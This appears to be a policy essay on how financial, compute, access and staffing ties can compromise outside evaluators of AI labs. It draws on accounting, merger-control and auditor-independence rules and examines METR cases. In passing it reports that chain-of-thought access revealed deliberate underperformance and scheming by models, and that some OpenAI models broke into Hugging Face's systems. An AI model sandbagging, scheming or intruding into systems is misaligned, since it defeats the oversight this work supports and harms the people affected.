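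A donor's shares in a lab can matter much more to the donor than its grant to an evaluator. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $2 million a year and owns 1% of a lab worth $500 billion, so its shares are worth $5 billion. If a bad report lowered the lab's value by 1%, the donor would lose $50 million, or 25 times the yearly grant. The size of the grant is therefore a poor guide to how much the donor has at stake, although having a large stake doesn't mean that the donor would try to soften the report, or even know about it in advance.

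Existing rules mostly don't cover donors who hold stakes in a lab. Rule 2-01 covers the auditor's own investments and some dealings with people who have significant influence over the client, which a donor with 1% of a lab is unlikely to have. METR bans gifts from lab employees, but its policy doesn't exclude other shareholders. One of its funders is Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, so a certifier would want to know what lab shares he and the foundation hold. Bak-Coleman criticises the AEF-1 standard for letting donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

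Public information on these stakes is patchy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor in Anthropic's 2021 funding round and the main funder of SaferAI, which rates labs' safety practices. The article isn't reliable enough to use as evidence. For example, it gives the same figure, $336 million, for one funder's spending on AI safety since 2017 and for that funder's spending on all causes since 2011. But a certifier could use the article to decide which records to request, starting with Anthropic's list of shareholders and SaferAI's accounts.

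Foundations have their own conflict rules. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the biggest funder in AI safety and says that most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving has its staff disclose conflicts to its lawyers, who can recommend an independent reviewer or have the staff member withdraw from the grant. This helps if the employee who handles a grant is close to a lab, but a certifier would still have to ask what the foundation and its main donors own.

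### When dependence becomes control

Accountants have to decide when a company must include another organisation in its own accounts, as if the two were one. They call this consolidation. In most countries outside the United States, listed companies follow the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), usually called IFRS 10. It defines control by three elements, and all of them have to be present:

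- power over the organisation, meaning existing rights to direct the activities that most affect its returns
- exposure to variable returns, which rise or fall with the organisation's performance
- the ability to use the power to affect those returns

In accounting, as in merger control, power over an organisation counts even if nobody has used it. When it is unclear whether a company's rights are strong enough to give it that power, accountants look at what the company can do in practice, such as whether it can approve senior managers without a contractual right to do so. They also look for signs of a special relationship, such as the organisation depending on the company for a significant part of its funding or for critical technology.

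IFRS 10 gives more weight to what a company can do in practice than to signs of dependence such as heavy funding. An evaluator that gets 80% of its income from a lab therefore isn't necessarily under the lab's control. The case that the lab has power over the evaluator would be much stronger if the evaluator's board also cleared each choice of director with the lab, though no contract required it. A certifier could likewise treat heavy funding as a reason to look for informal power.

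The second element is harder to apply to an evaluator. A lab that makes a grant gets no dividend and normally loses nothing beyond the grant if the evaluator fails. It may benefit from a favourable report, and IFRS 10 counts some non-monetary benefits as returns, such as access to proprietary knowledge. But it is doubtful whether a good safety rating counts as a return on the evaluator's performance. A lab could therefore have a lot of power over an evaluator and still not have to consolidate it. A certifier should keep the test of power but ask whether the lab would benefit from a favourable report, instead of looking for a financial return.

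#### People who act for the lab

IFRS 10 also requires accountants to count the rights of a company's de facto agents together with the company's own. De facto agents act on the company's behalf even without a contract to do so, and they may include a party that can't finance itself without the company's support.

Suppose a lab can appoint one of an evaluator's five directors and a foundation can appoint two, so neither has a majority alone. If the foundation gets nearly all its money from the lab and follows the lab's wishes, a certifier should count all three directors as the lab's, which gives the lab a majority.

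A lab can tell its employees what to do at work, but normally not how to spend their own money, so their jobs alone don't make them its agents when they donate. A lab that matched employees' donations only to charities on its own list would have more control, at least over the matching money.

#### The US rules after Enron

Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had kept large debts out of its accounts by placing them in separate entities. Under the practice of the time, a small outside investment, often only 3% of an entity's assets, could be enough to avoid consolidation. In 2003, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, introduced a new test for what it calls variable-interest entities. After later changes, it works roughly like this:

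1. Check whether the entity is exempt. Non-profits generally are. Many ordinary businesses are too, but they can lose the exemption if, for example, the company under review provides more than half of their equity and other loss-bearing finance.
2. Look for a variable interest, such as a shareholding, loan or guarantee that exposes the company to the entity's gains or losses. A lab that only buys tests at a normal price usually doesn't have one.
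3. Decide whether the entity is a variable-interest entity. It is one if its owners have invested too little for it to operate without more loss-bearing support, or if they lack the usual powers and risks of owners. Some arrangements with disproportionately few votes also qualify.
4. Find the primary beneficiary. This party can direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and its possible losses or benefits could be significant to the entity. It must consolidate the entity.

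Suppose an evaluator is set up as a company. Its founders invest $100,000, and a lab lends it $10 million that it has to repay only if it makes enough money. The loan agreement gives the lab the final say over the evaluator's budget, staff and work. The lab owns no shares, but the founders don't run the business and their $100,000 can't absorb much of a loss, so the lab would probably be the primary beneficiary.

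If the same founders had set up a non-profit, an accountant would usually stop at the first step because of the exemption for non-profits. But the exemption doesn't protect a non-profit that businesses use to get around the rules, and a non-profit can still count as a related party when accountants examine another entity. Separate US rules can also require one non-profit to consolidate another, for example if it controls the other's board and has an economic interest in it.

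These limits wouldn't cover most gifts and grants to evaluators such as METR and Transluce. IFRS 10 has no general exemption for non-profits, and its interpretations committee has confirmed that one entity can control another without owning shares in it. IFRS 10 is the better model for a certifier, as long as the certifier changes the part about returns. An evaluator's absence from a lab's consolidated accounts is weak evidence of independence in either system.

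### Can money affect findings without control?

The best-known evidence linking funding to favourable findings comes from medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. The usual checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference.

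A company can sponsor a research group's study without owning the group, so the tests of control would miss many of these relationships. The review doesn't show that money alone changed the results, because drug companies often help design the trials they pay for and may choose to fund treatments that are more likely to work. It also doesn't cover AI evaluations or gifts from people who merely own shares in a company. It gives a certifier a good reason to look at funding, but no way to calculate how much a particular grant would bias a safety report.

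In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that passing a donation through a charity doesn't remove the donor's influence over an evaluator. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded charities that funded the inspectors of oil companies. He also cites METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Rule 2-01 has a similar standard for auditors, based on what a reasonable investor would conclude.

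Many of these gifts are unrestricted, so the donor can't direct the money to a harmless project or forbid an awkward one. Transluce refuses any funding that would give a funder editorial control or put areas of research off limits. But the evaluator still knows that the donor can decide not to give again.

Having many donors helps with that problem, since losing one would hurt less, but it helps less if they all made their money from the same lab. If ten donors each provide 5% of an evaluator's income and all hold mostly Anthropic shares, a fall in those shares could affect half of that income. Pooled funding, in which several funders pay into a common fund, has the same weakness if they all depend on one company.

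Some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, as Bak-Coleman expects his critics to point out. This removes a strong motive, because the donors can no longer profit personally. But the charity still has more to give away if the lab does well, so a smaller conflict remains until the charity sells the shares.

Disclosure lets readers judge the conflict. Without Transluce's policy, outsiders couldn't easily find out about the 32%. But disclosure doesn't make the evaluator any less dependent, and most people who see a certificate won't look up the evaluator's donors.

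The most persuasive reply is that evaluators do criticise labs their donors have invested in. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a 2025 grant of $548,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and names Tallinn as the source. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. If Tallinn still owned Anthropic shares then, METR was criticising a company in which one of its donors had a stake.

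This is good evidence that the grant didn't buy METR's silence. It doesn't show what METR would do if most of its income came from Anthropic's shareholders, and nobody outside an evaluator can see the criticisms it decided to leave out. Bak-Coleman's objection is also partly about public trust, which honest reports may not be enough to win. A certifier can consider an evaluator's record of criticism, but it should still ask what would happen to the evaluator's budget if its largest donors objected to the next report.

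## Compute, model access and permission to publish

An evaluator that refuses a lab's money still needs things that only the lab can give it. METR won't accept donations from lab employees, but it can't test an unreleased model until the developer gives it access, and it has sometimes needed the developer's approval to publish its findings.

A lab has more power over an evaluator if nobody else can provide what it supplies. Several cloud companies sell general-purpose computing power, and many of them also sell access to released models. Anthropic distributes its models through Amazon and Google as well as directly, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). An evaluator that lost free access to a released Anthropic model could therefore buy access from either company if it had the money, although both have invested in Anthropic. But only the lab can provide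 an unreleased model, its raw chain of thought, or a "helpful-only" version, which answers harmful requests as well as harmless ones, and only the lab can permit publication of its confidential information.

### Economic dependence in EU merger control

EU merger officials accept that one company can control another through economic dependence, but only in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission's merger notice gives the same example as the Commission's ownership declaration, a long-term supply agreement "coupled with structural links", and adds loans from a supplier or customer. The notice doesn't define a structural link, but a shareholding or a right to appoint directors would be an obvious one.

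The arrangement also has to last. In a 2005 case about the Le Méridien hotels, the Commission considered management contracts of at least 10 to 15 years long enough to give lasting control, but considered three years too short. In *CCIE/GTE* in 1992, it found no control because the commercial agreements were temporary. It also doesn't normally treat a franchisor as controlling its franchisees, even if the franchisor owns essential parts of their assets, because franchisees usually run their businesses on their own account.

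Requiring a structural link makes sense in merger control, where a finding of control means treating two companies as one business. A farm that sells all its milk to one supermarket chain depends on that chain, but the two are not one business. A certifier should drop the requirement, because a lab can put pressure on an evaluator without owning any of it. The certifier should instead ask whether the lab could use the evaluator's dependence to influence the evaluator's work, which is similar to what UK merger officials ask.

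### How the UK authority assessed AI partnerships

In the UK, a commercial agreement can give one company material influence over another without any shareholding. It could do this by making the second company economically dependent on the first, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered how this applies to compute in four decisions on partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers.

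The earliest decision is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024). Mistral, a French AI developer, had committed to using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The CMA reasoned that a compute agreement can give the supplier material influence if the developer becomes so dependent on the supplier that the supplier can affect the developer's commercial policy. Relevant terms include exclusivity and restrictions on how the developer sells its technology. The CMA found that Azure accounted for a relatively modest share of the compute Mistral had under contract, and that Mistral had used other cloud companies before. The agreement gave Microsoft no other form of influence, such as a requirement that Microsoft consent to Mistral's plans.

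#### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had a much stronger position at OpenAI. The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. During the investigation, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) therefore deals with whether this influence had grown into de facto control.

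Microsoft had few formal powers over OpenAI. It could not appoint a director, and its vetoes were mostly the usual investor protections. But for years it was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute, while OpenAI's need for compute grew rapidly. The CMA concluded from internal documents and OpenAI's submissions that this gave Microsoft a way to exert "significant pressure", which might affect OpenAI's incentives to act independently.

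In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusivity arrangement. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over new computing capacity, and OpenAI could go elsewhere for any shortfall. Microsoft also let OpenAI build additional capacity with others, mainly for research and training. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies use the models in their own software. By then OpenAI had also raised money from new investors and made some commercial decisions that didn't suit Microsoft. The CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's policy but could not determine it. Because the level of control had not changed, there was no merger to review, and it was too late for the CMA to act on the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019.

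For any one unreleased model, an evaluator is in a similar position to OpenAI before 2025, because the lab is the only supplier of access. Across all its work, an evaluator with access to five labs' models is closer to Mistral's position, since losing one lab would stop only part of its testing. A certifier should consider dependence at both levels, because an evaluator that could easily survive losing a lab might still soften a report to keep access to that lab's next model.

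The case also shows the risk of relying on an organisation's account of its own independence. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it instead described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. An evaluator that hopes to keep a lab's goodwill may be just as reluctant to describe the lab's power over it. The CMA checked what it was told against internal documents, and a certifier should likewise ask to see the evaluator's correspondence with the lab.

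#### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

In the Google case, the CMA found no material influence. Anthropic got compute from both Amazon and Google, and appeared to have arranged its supply so that it wouldn't depend on either alone. Google had a right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the two companies, mostly about technical matters.

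Embedded evaluators may talk to a lab's engineers every day. Messages about how to run a test are much less worrying than messages about how to word a conclusion.

Google's consultation right was in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of it only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon, so even an authority that can legally demand documents can take a while to find such a letter.

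In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA based its decision on size and did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, the threshold at the time, and the two companies did not together supply 25% of any relevant product or service in the UK. The CMA did say that compute agreements and consultation rights could contribute to material influence. The outcome is therefore not evidence that a company in Amazon's position has no influence, and a certifier should read the reasons for any merger clearance that an applicant submits.

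| Partnership and date of decision | Investment | Compute | Basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, May 2024 | €15 million in convertible bonds, worth less than 1% of Mistral if converted | Modest share of Mistral's contracted compute | No material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | $4 billion in notes convertible into non-voting shares | Non-exclusive, with Amazon as primary cloud provider | Turnover and share of supply; influence left undecided |
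| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | Non-voting shares and convertible debt | Non-exclusive, with Amazon as primary cloud provider | No material influence; turnover also too low |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | More than $13 billion, making Microsoft the largest investor | Exclusive until January 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no move to de facto control |

Some businesses worried about the CMA's approach to dependence. *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, from the regulatory news service MLex, called the test so vague and broad that it could cast suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer. A certifier who adopted the test unchanged would have the same problem with evaluators. The certifier could make the test more definite by asking how much of the evaluator's work would stop if the lab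 withdrew, how soon the lab could withdraw, and what other decisions need the lab's consent.

### The cost of changing supplier

In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff at the US Federal Trade Commission describe Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and both of Anthropic's partnerships, but do not assess whether anyone broke the law. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considers the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025). The report is still useful to a certifier because the staff saw confidential contracts.

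The FTC found that the AI developers had to spend a large portion of the cloud companies' investments on those companies' cloud services. Free credits from a lab are even more restricted, since an evaluator can spend them only on that lab's models. A cash grant of the same value would let the evaluator test other labs' models or hire someone.

FTC staff also warned that exclusivity terms and technical barriers in the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change suppliers. An evaluator may have similar trouble if it has built its testing software around one lab's tools and uses that lab's models to grade answers. Free credits from a second lab won't help much until the evaluator has rewritten the software and checked that the new grader gives comparable scores. A certifier could ask the evaluator to repeat a small part of its work with another supplier and see how long this takes.

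### Putting a price on free compute

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, and some decline. In its post on external testing, OpenAI says payment can be money, credits for using its models, or both, and never depends on the results. A certifier needs to put a price on the credits to compare them with cash.

When a public body gives a company something other than money, the EU regulation on small subsidies requires state-aid officials to convert the help into an equivalent cash grant before tax. For goods or services, the value is normally the market price minus whatever the recipient pays. If the help comes in instalments, they discount the later ones to their value at the time of the award.

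Suppose a lab gives an evaluator credits with a list price of $1 million now and another $1 million in a year. Other customers of this size usually get 20% off, so each batch has a market value of $0.8 million. At a discount rate of 5%, the whole grant is worth:

$0.8 million + ($0.8 million ÷ 1.05) = $1.56 million

To test dependence, the certifier should look at one year at a time. If the evaluator also gets $4 million a year in cash from donors unconnected to the lab, the lab's share of the evaluator's total support depends heavily on which price the certifier uses.

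| Price for one year's credits | Value | Lab's share of total support |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $1 million | 20% |
| Market price after the usual discount | $0.8 million | 16.7% |
| The lab's own cost of running the models, if this is $0.2 million | $0.2 million | 4.8% |

The market price is the best of the three because it is roughly what the evaluator would have to pay if the gift stopped. The lab might prefer to report its own cost, which would put the evaluator far below the 15% threshold at which EU auditing rules call for extra checks. The certifier should also ask how many credits the evaluator used. If it used only a tenth of them, it could probably manage without the rest.

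This method doesn't work for unreleased models, which have no market price. A short test of one might use only $20,000 of computing, but the evaluator couldn't buy the same test elsewhere at any price. The certifier should record the $20,000 as funding and separately list the tests that the evaluator couldn't run without the lab.

### Who sees the results first, and who sees the models first

The European Commission's current state-aid framework for research, development and innovation, adopted in October 2022, also restricts preferential access. Companies that can exert decisive influence over a research organisation, for example as shareholders or members, may not have preferential access to its results. The framework defines a research organisation as one whose primary goal is to do independent research or to spread the results widely through teaching, publication or the transfer of knowledge,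 whatever its legal form or sources of funding. If it also does commercial work, it must account for that work separately.

Without this rule, a company could benefit from a public subsidy by controlling the organisation that received it. A guide by the law firm CMS explains that independent research and the non-discriminatory publication of results count as non-economic activities. Research on behalf of companies is economic, and officials must make sure the client doesn't receive hidden aid. An evaluator that does both kinds of work could keep separate accounts to show a certifier which of its reports a lab paid for.

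The preferential-access rule applies only to companies with decisive influence, so it wouldn't cover a lab that supplies all of an evaluator's compute but has no shares, votes or vetoes. A certifier could extend the rule to every lab with a significant tie to the evaluator. The rule would then need an exception letting a lab see findings about its own models before the public does, because the lab may have to repair a security flaw or correct a factual mistake.

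These reasons don't apply to findings about other labs. Suppose an evaluator compares the safeguards of five labs and sends the full draft to the one that gives it free compute, two weeks before the others see anything. That lab could learn about its competitors' weaknesses and prepare its publicity. To prevent this, the evaluator could send each lab only the part about its own models and send all the parts on the same day.

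A lab might also see results without receiving a draft. When an evaluator tests a model on the lab's servers, its questions and the model's answers pass through the lab's systems. OpenAI offers some assessors zero data retention, which means it doesn't store this material. Without such an arrangement, a lab could work out what the evaluator had found, or train its next model to do well on the same questions.

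The evaluator gets preferential access too, because it sees models before other researchers do. It can publish on launch day, which helps it attract donors and staff. A consulting firm with this access could use what it learned to sell advice about the model. The state-aid rule doesn't cover these advantages to the evaluator, since its purpose is to stop companies from benefiting unfairly from research organisations. The certifier should check whether other qualified evaluators can get the same access on the same terms.

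### How access affects the findings

A lab can influence a report by limiting what the evaluator can examine. OpenAI says that by default it gives assessors models intended for public release or production use. Where it considers deeper access necessary, it has provided early versions of models, some of its own test results, and models with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the models' chain of thought directly.

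According to OpenAI, access to the chain of thought let assessors find cases of deliberate underperformance or scheming that might not have been visible otherwise. An evaluator that sees only the final answers could honestly report finding neither, which might reassure readers who don't know what the evaluator could see. The AI Evaluator Forum letter therefore asks embedded evaluators to disclose the nature of their access. A certifier could also ask for a list of requests that the lab refused, since an evaluator's access may look generous to readers who don't know what else it requested.

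Some tests need more computing and expertise than most evaluators have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected others. The review was probably more useful than a weak attempt to repeat the work, but the assessors had to rely on evidence OpenAI had produced and selected. A certificate should distinguish evaluators that run their own tests from those that review a lab's tests.

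### Permission to publish

OpenAI says it reviews and approves assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have published reports after such a review. OpenAI also released illustrative excerpts from its contracts, which give the company rights that go beyond those two purposes.

One contract excerpt lets assessors use their work for research and academic publication if the use isn't commercial, discloses no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. It doesn't list grounds for refusing approval. The contract as excerpted would therefore let OpenAI refuse because it disliked the conclusions, though in practice it may well refuse only over confidentiality and accuracy.

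The definition of confidential information is broad enough to include the outputs of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. If an evaluator tests an early version in May and OpenAI releases a different one in June, the results from May are still confidential. So are results from a helpful-only version, which OpenAI doesn't intend to release. Under another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model may be obsolete.

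One of the excerpts makes the contract's own terms confidential, so an evaluator might breach the contract by showing it to a certifier. The certifier should get the lab's agreement to this disclosure before considering the application. The AI Evaluator Forum letter goes further and asks evaluators to tell the public about the broader terms of an evaluation.

#### Approval, redaction and comment

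A lab has much more power over an evaluator if it can approve reports than if it can only remove certain details, and it has the least if it can only comment. UK merger control is a better guide to these rights than the EU's, which focuses on strategic vetoes. In the Microsoft and OpenAI decision, the CMA said that a right to consent to a developer's commercial activities can contribute to material influence or control. Reports are an evaluator's main product, so a lab's right to block their publication is comparable.

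A certifier could reasonably refuse evaluators whose contracts give a lab an unlimited right to approve what they publish. It could accept redactions for listed reasons, such as trade secrets, but somebody has to decide whether a particular passage qualifies. The CMA's decisions contain many redactions that companies requested for commercial confidentiality, and the CMA, as a public authority, decides whether to accept such requests. In AI evaluation, the lab often decides for itself. An outside lawyer or the certifier could instead read the passage in confidence and settle the dispute.

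Redactions can matter a great deal even if the lab has good reasons for them. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which considers the danger from models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

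METR was at least able to tell readers this, and a certifier should require every contract to let the evaluator state whether the missing material makes the lab look better or worse. Such a statement wouldn't reveal the trade secret, and it would make it harder for a lab to use redactions to improve its image. The letter also asks that evaluators be able to speak directly to a lab's board, so that directors could hear about evidence the public can't see.

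### The fear of losing future access

An evaluator with full rights to publish may still soften a report because it wants to test the next model. Bak-Coleman argues that the AEF-1 standard can't deal with this. He imagines an evaluator who worries that he won't be invited back unless his report is glowing, and so writes a favourable one. AEF-1's checklist has no specific question that would detect this.

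An evaluator can disclose a payment or a contract, but disclosure may miss its fear of losing access, because nobody may have written that fear down or mentioned it. The evaluator can have this fear without any threat from the lab, which may not want a softer report. The evaluator may not know how much the fear affected its own wording.

Longer contracts can still reduce the fear of losing access, as they do with fees. A contract could guarantee the evaluator access to every major model for three years, with at least the same depth of access as it had to the first, and let the lab end it early only for listed reasons such as a security breach. The UK's OpenAI case supports this approach, since Microsoft's hold over OpenAI weakened in 2025 partly because the two companies had changed their compute contract.

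Even with such a guarantee, the pressure would return as the end of the three years approached, unless someone other than the lab decided on renewal. The lab could also follow the contract while being unhelpful, for example by answering questions slowly or delivering the model two days before the launch. The contract would therefore have to set deadlines and specify which staff the evaluator may interview. A long guarantee would also protect an evaluator that does poor work.

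One way around this last problem is to require the lab to give access to whichever qualified organisation the certifier or a pooled fund chooses. Evaluators would then worry about pleasing the body that chooses them, but it would have less reason than the lab to want a favourable report.

The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks labs to embed several evaluators and to let them say where their conclusions differ. This would make an unusually lenient report easier to notice. It could also make each evaluator easier to replace, and therefore more afraid of losing access, unless the contracts protected all of them.

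How often labs punish critics is hard to measure, because a lab can punish one just by not inviting it. The public record on METR is encouraging. In May 2026 METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, and by October Anthropic had begun giving it employee-like access. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and journalists would probably notice if a lab dropped it after a bad report. A new evaluator with four employees lacks that protection, so it needs a guarantee more and is less able to negotiate one.

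## Staff who move between labs and evaluators

A contract that guarantees an evaluator three years of access to a lab's models doesn't stop the evaluator's assessors from wanting to work at that lab next year. Others may still work part-time for the lab, own shares from an old job there or be married to one of its executives. Ownership charts and accounts won't show most of these ties, so a certifier has to ask about individual assessors.

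US securities law has the most detailed rules on this. The SEC's Rule 2-01 restricts auditors' employment and family ties to the companies they audit. Its current approach to employment dates from the SEC's *Final Rule*, which took effect in February 2001. After Enron collapsed, Congress added a cooling-off period in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

### The reasonable-investor standard

Under Rule 2-01's general standard, an auditor isn't independent if the auditor can't judge everything in the audit objectively and impartially, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor can't. Officials can rarely prove what an auditor was thinking, so they rely heavily on the second test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021) describes the aim as independence "both in fact and in appearance".

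The imagined investor knows all the facts, so a rumour about an auditor isn't enough. But those facts include every relationship between the auditor and the company, its managers and its directors, according to CAQ (2021), an association of American audit firms. A certifier could use the same standard with a reasonable reader of safety reports in place of the investor.

The SEC also considers whether a relationship would have auditors check their own work. Former lab staff and consultants can easily end up doing this. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and contributed to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Persuasion and mental health are different topics, so he may not have reviewed anything he had worked on, but readers would need to know about the consulting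 to judge that for themselves.

### Covered persons and their families

A large audit firm can't track the relatives of all its employees, so the family rules apply only to "covered persons". These are the audit team, everyone who supervises it, the other partners in the lead partner's office, and partners or managers who do at least ten hours of other work for the client.

At a small evaluator, nearly everyone would be a covered person or work alongside one. METR has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). A certifier could simply apply the rules to the whole staff. It should certainly include directors who never run a test. For example, Bak-Coleman notes that the chief executive of Guidelight, another evaluator, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

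An audit firm isn't independent if a covered person's close family member has a job at the client with influence over its accounts, or held one at any time during the period the audit covers. A seat on the board counts as such a job. Close family members are spouses or equivalent partners, parents, children and siblings.

An auditor's brother can therefore work in the client's warehouse. At a lab, a much larger part of the workforce holds jobs that matter, because those jobs influence the models, the safeguards or the evidence that evaluators see. Lab employees also often own shares, so an assessor's spouse who works at the lab in any job could lose a lot of money from a bad report.

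### When auditors change jobs

An audit firm loses its independence if any of its current professional staff also work for the client or sit on the client's board, even if they have nothing to do with the audit. This is the easiest employment rule for a certifier to copy.

The Sarbanes-Oxley cooling-off period covers auditors who *join the client*. A member of the audit team can't take a job overseeing the client's financial reporting, such as chief financial officer, until the team has completed a full audit year without them. The wait can be much longer than a year. Suppose a company files its annual report every 1 March, and an auditor last works on its accounts in June 2025. Each audit year starts the day after the filing, so the first full one without this auditor runs from 2 March 2026 to 1 March 2027, and the auditor has to wait about 21 months.

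The penalty falls on the audit firm, which can no longer audit that client. The same penalty would seem harsh on an evaluator that can't stop its staff from leaving, but certifiers have few alternatives. California, where METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are based, voids most contracts that forbid people from taking a new job. A certifier could instead make the lab promise not to put recent assessors in charge of dealing with their old employer.

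EU law has a longer cooling-off period. The lead auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer has to wait at least two years before taking a senior management post or board seat there.

A different part of Rule 2-01 covers movement *from the client to the auditor*, and it sets no fixed waiting period. Former client employees can join the audit firm, but they can't take part in or influence an audit of any period when they worked for the client. The ethics rules for US federal officials set a fixed period of one year. Officials should generally stay out of specific matters involving an employer they left within that time, unless their agency allows it.

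Evaluations don't cover accounting periods, so a certifier would have to adapt the SEC's version. It could bar former lab staff from assessing any model or safeguard they helped build. An engineer who designed a lab's monitoring system in 2023 shouldn't assess that system in 2026 if the lab still uses it. A one-year rule would allow the engineer to do so, and it would also bar a former lab recruiter for a year from assessing models the recruiter had no part in building.

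Former lab employees may still hold shares, which they may be unable to sell if the lab isn't listed on a stock exchange. Some have also signed agreements that restrict what they can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to agree not to disparage the company, and warned them in the paperwork that they could lose their vested shares if they refused. It then dropped the practice and released most former staff from the agreements. Confidentiality agreements remain common, and a former employee bound by one may have to leave something they learned at the lab out of a report. The certifier should ask to see these agreements.

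### Three cases at METR

METR says its highest priority is accurate and impartial assessments. It commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing in its reports any that remain. People have raised questions about three of its assessments in 2026.

#### An assessor in job talks with Anthropic

METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research on 5 November. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the assessment drew on internal data covering about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Bak-Coleman, linking to the process disclosures in METR's report, writes that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

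The assessor didn't yet work for Anthropic, so Rule 2-01's employment rules wouldn't apply. The general standard probably would, since a reasonable reader might doubt that someone can judge a company impartially while asking it for a job. Under American accountants' professional code, auditors who discuss a job with a client have to tell their firm and leave the audit until they have turned the job down or stopped looking for it. California has a similar rule for public employees. According to Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual*, state law forbids University of California staff to take part in government decisions that directly relate to a prospective employer.

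Someone applying for a job at Anthropic might well pass the company's own test of independence, which concerns equity and dependence. But the job would probably come with shares, which could be worth a great deal around the time of a public offering. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. That makes a lab's salary less tempting, but a non-profit can't match the shares.

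METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks. A certifier would also need to know when they began, what the assessor worked on afterwards, and whether METR considered taking that person off the team.

#### A former OpenAI employee

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI for METR around September 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, covered OpenAI among other labs. Bak-Coleman points out that the report credits Cunningham under "Evaluations and infrastructure" but doesn't list his recent job at OpenAI in its checklist for AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard.

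The report covers February and March 2026, after Cunningham had left OpenAI, so the SEC's rule on former employees would let him take part. A one-year cooling-off period would have kept him out of any assessment of OpenAI until about September 2026. *PNAS* has authors disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months, so he would have to disclose his OpenAI job until September 2029. His case seems a much smaller problem than the job talks, because he had already left and nothing public suggests that he assessed his own work. Adding a line about his old job would still have been easy. A certifier would also want to know whether he kept any OpenAI shares.

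#### An investigator's spouse on OpenAI's board

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), dated 26 August, covers the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems and names three investigators. Curi reported in September that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. News of the appointment came around 9 September. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

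The foundation appoints the directors of the OpenAI company, so a certifier should treat a seat on the foundation's board as a seat at OpenAI. Rule 2-01 similarly counts organisations that control an audit client as part of the client. Going by the dates METR gives, the family rule wouldn't have barred the investigator from this investigation, but it would bar them from later assessments of OpenAI for as long as Christiano sits on the foundation's board.

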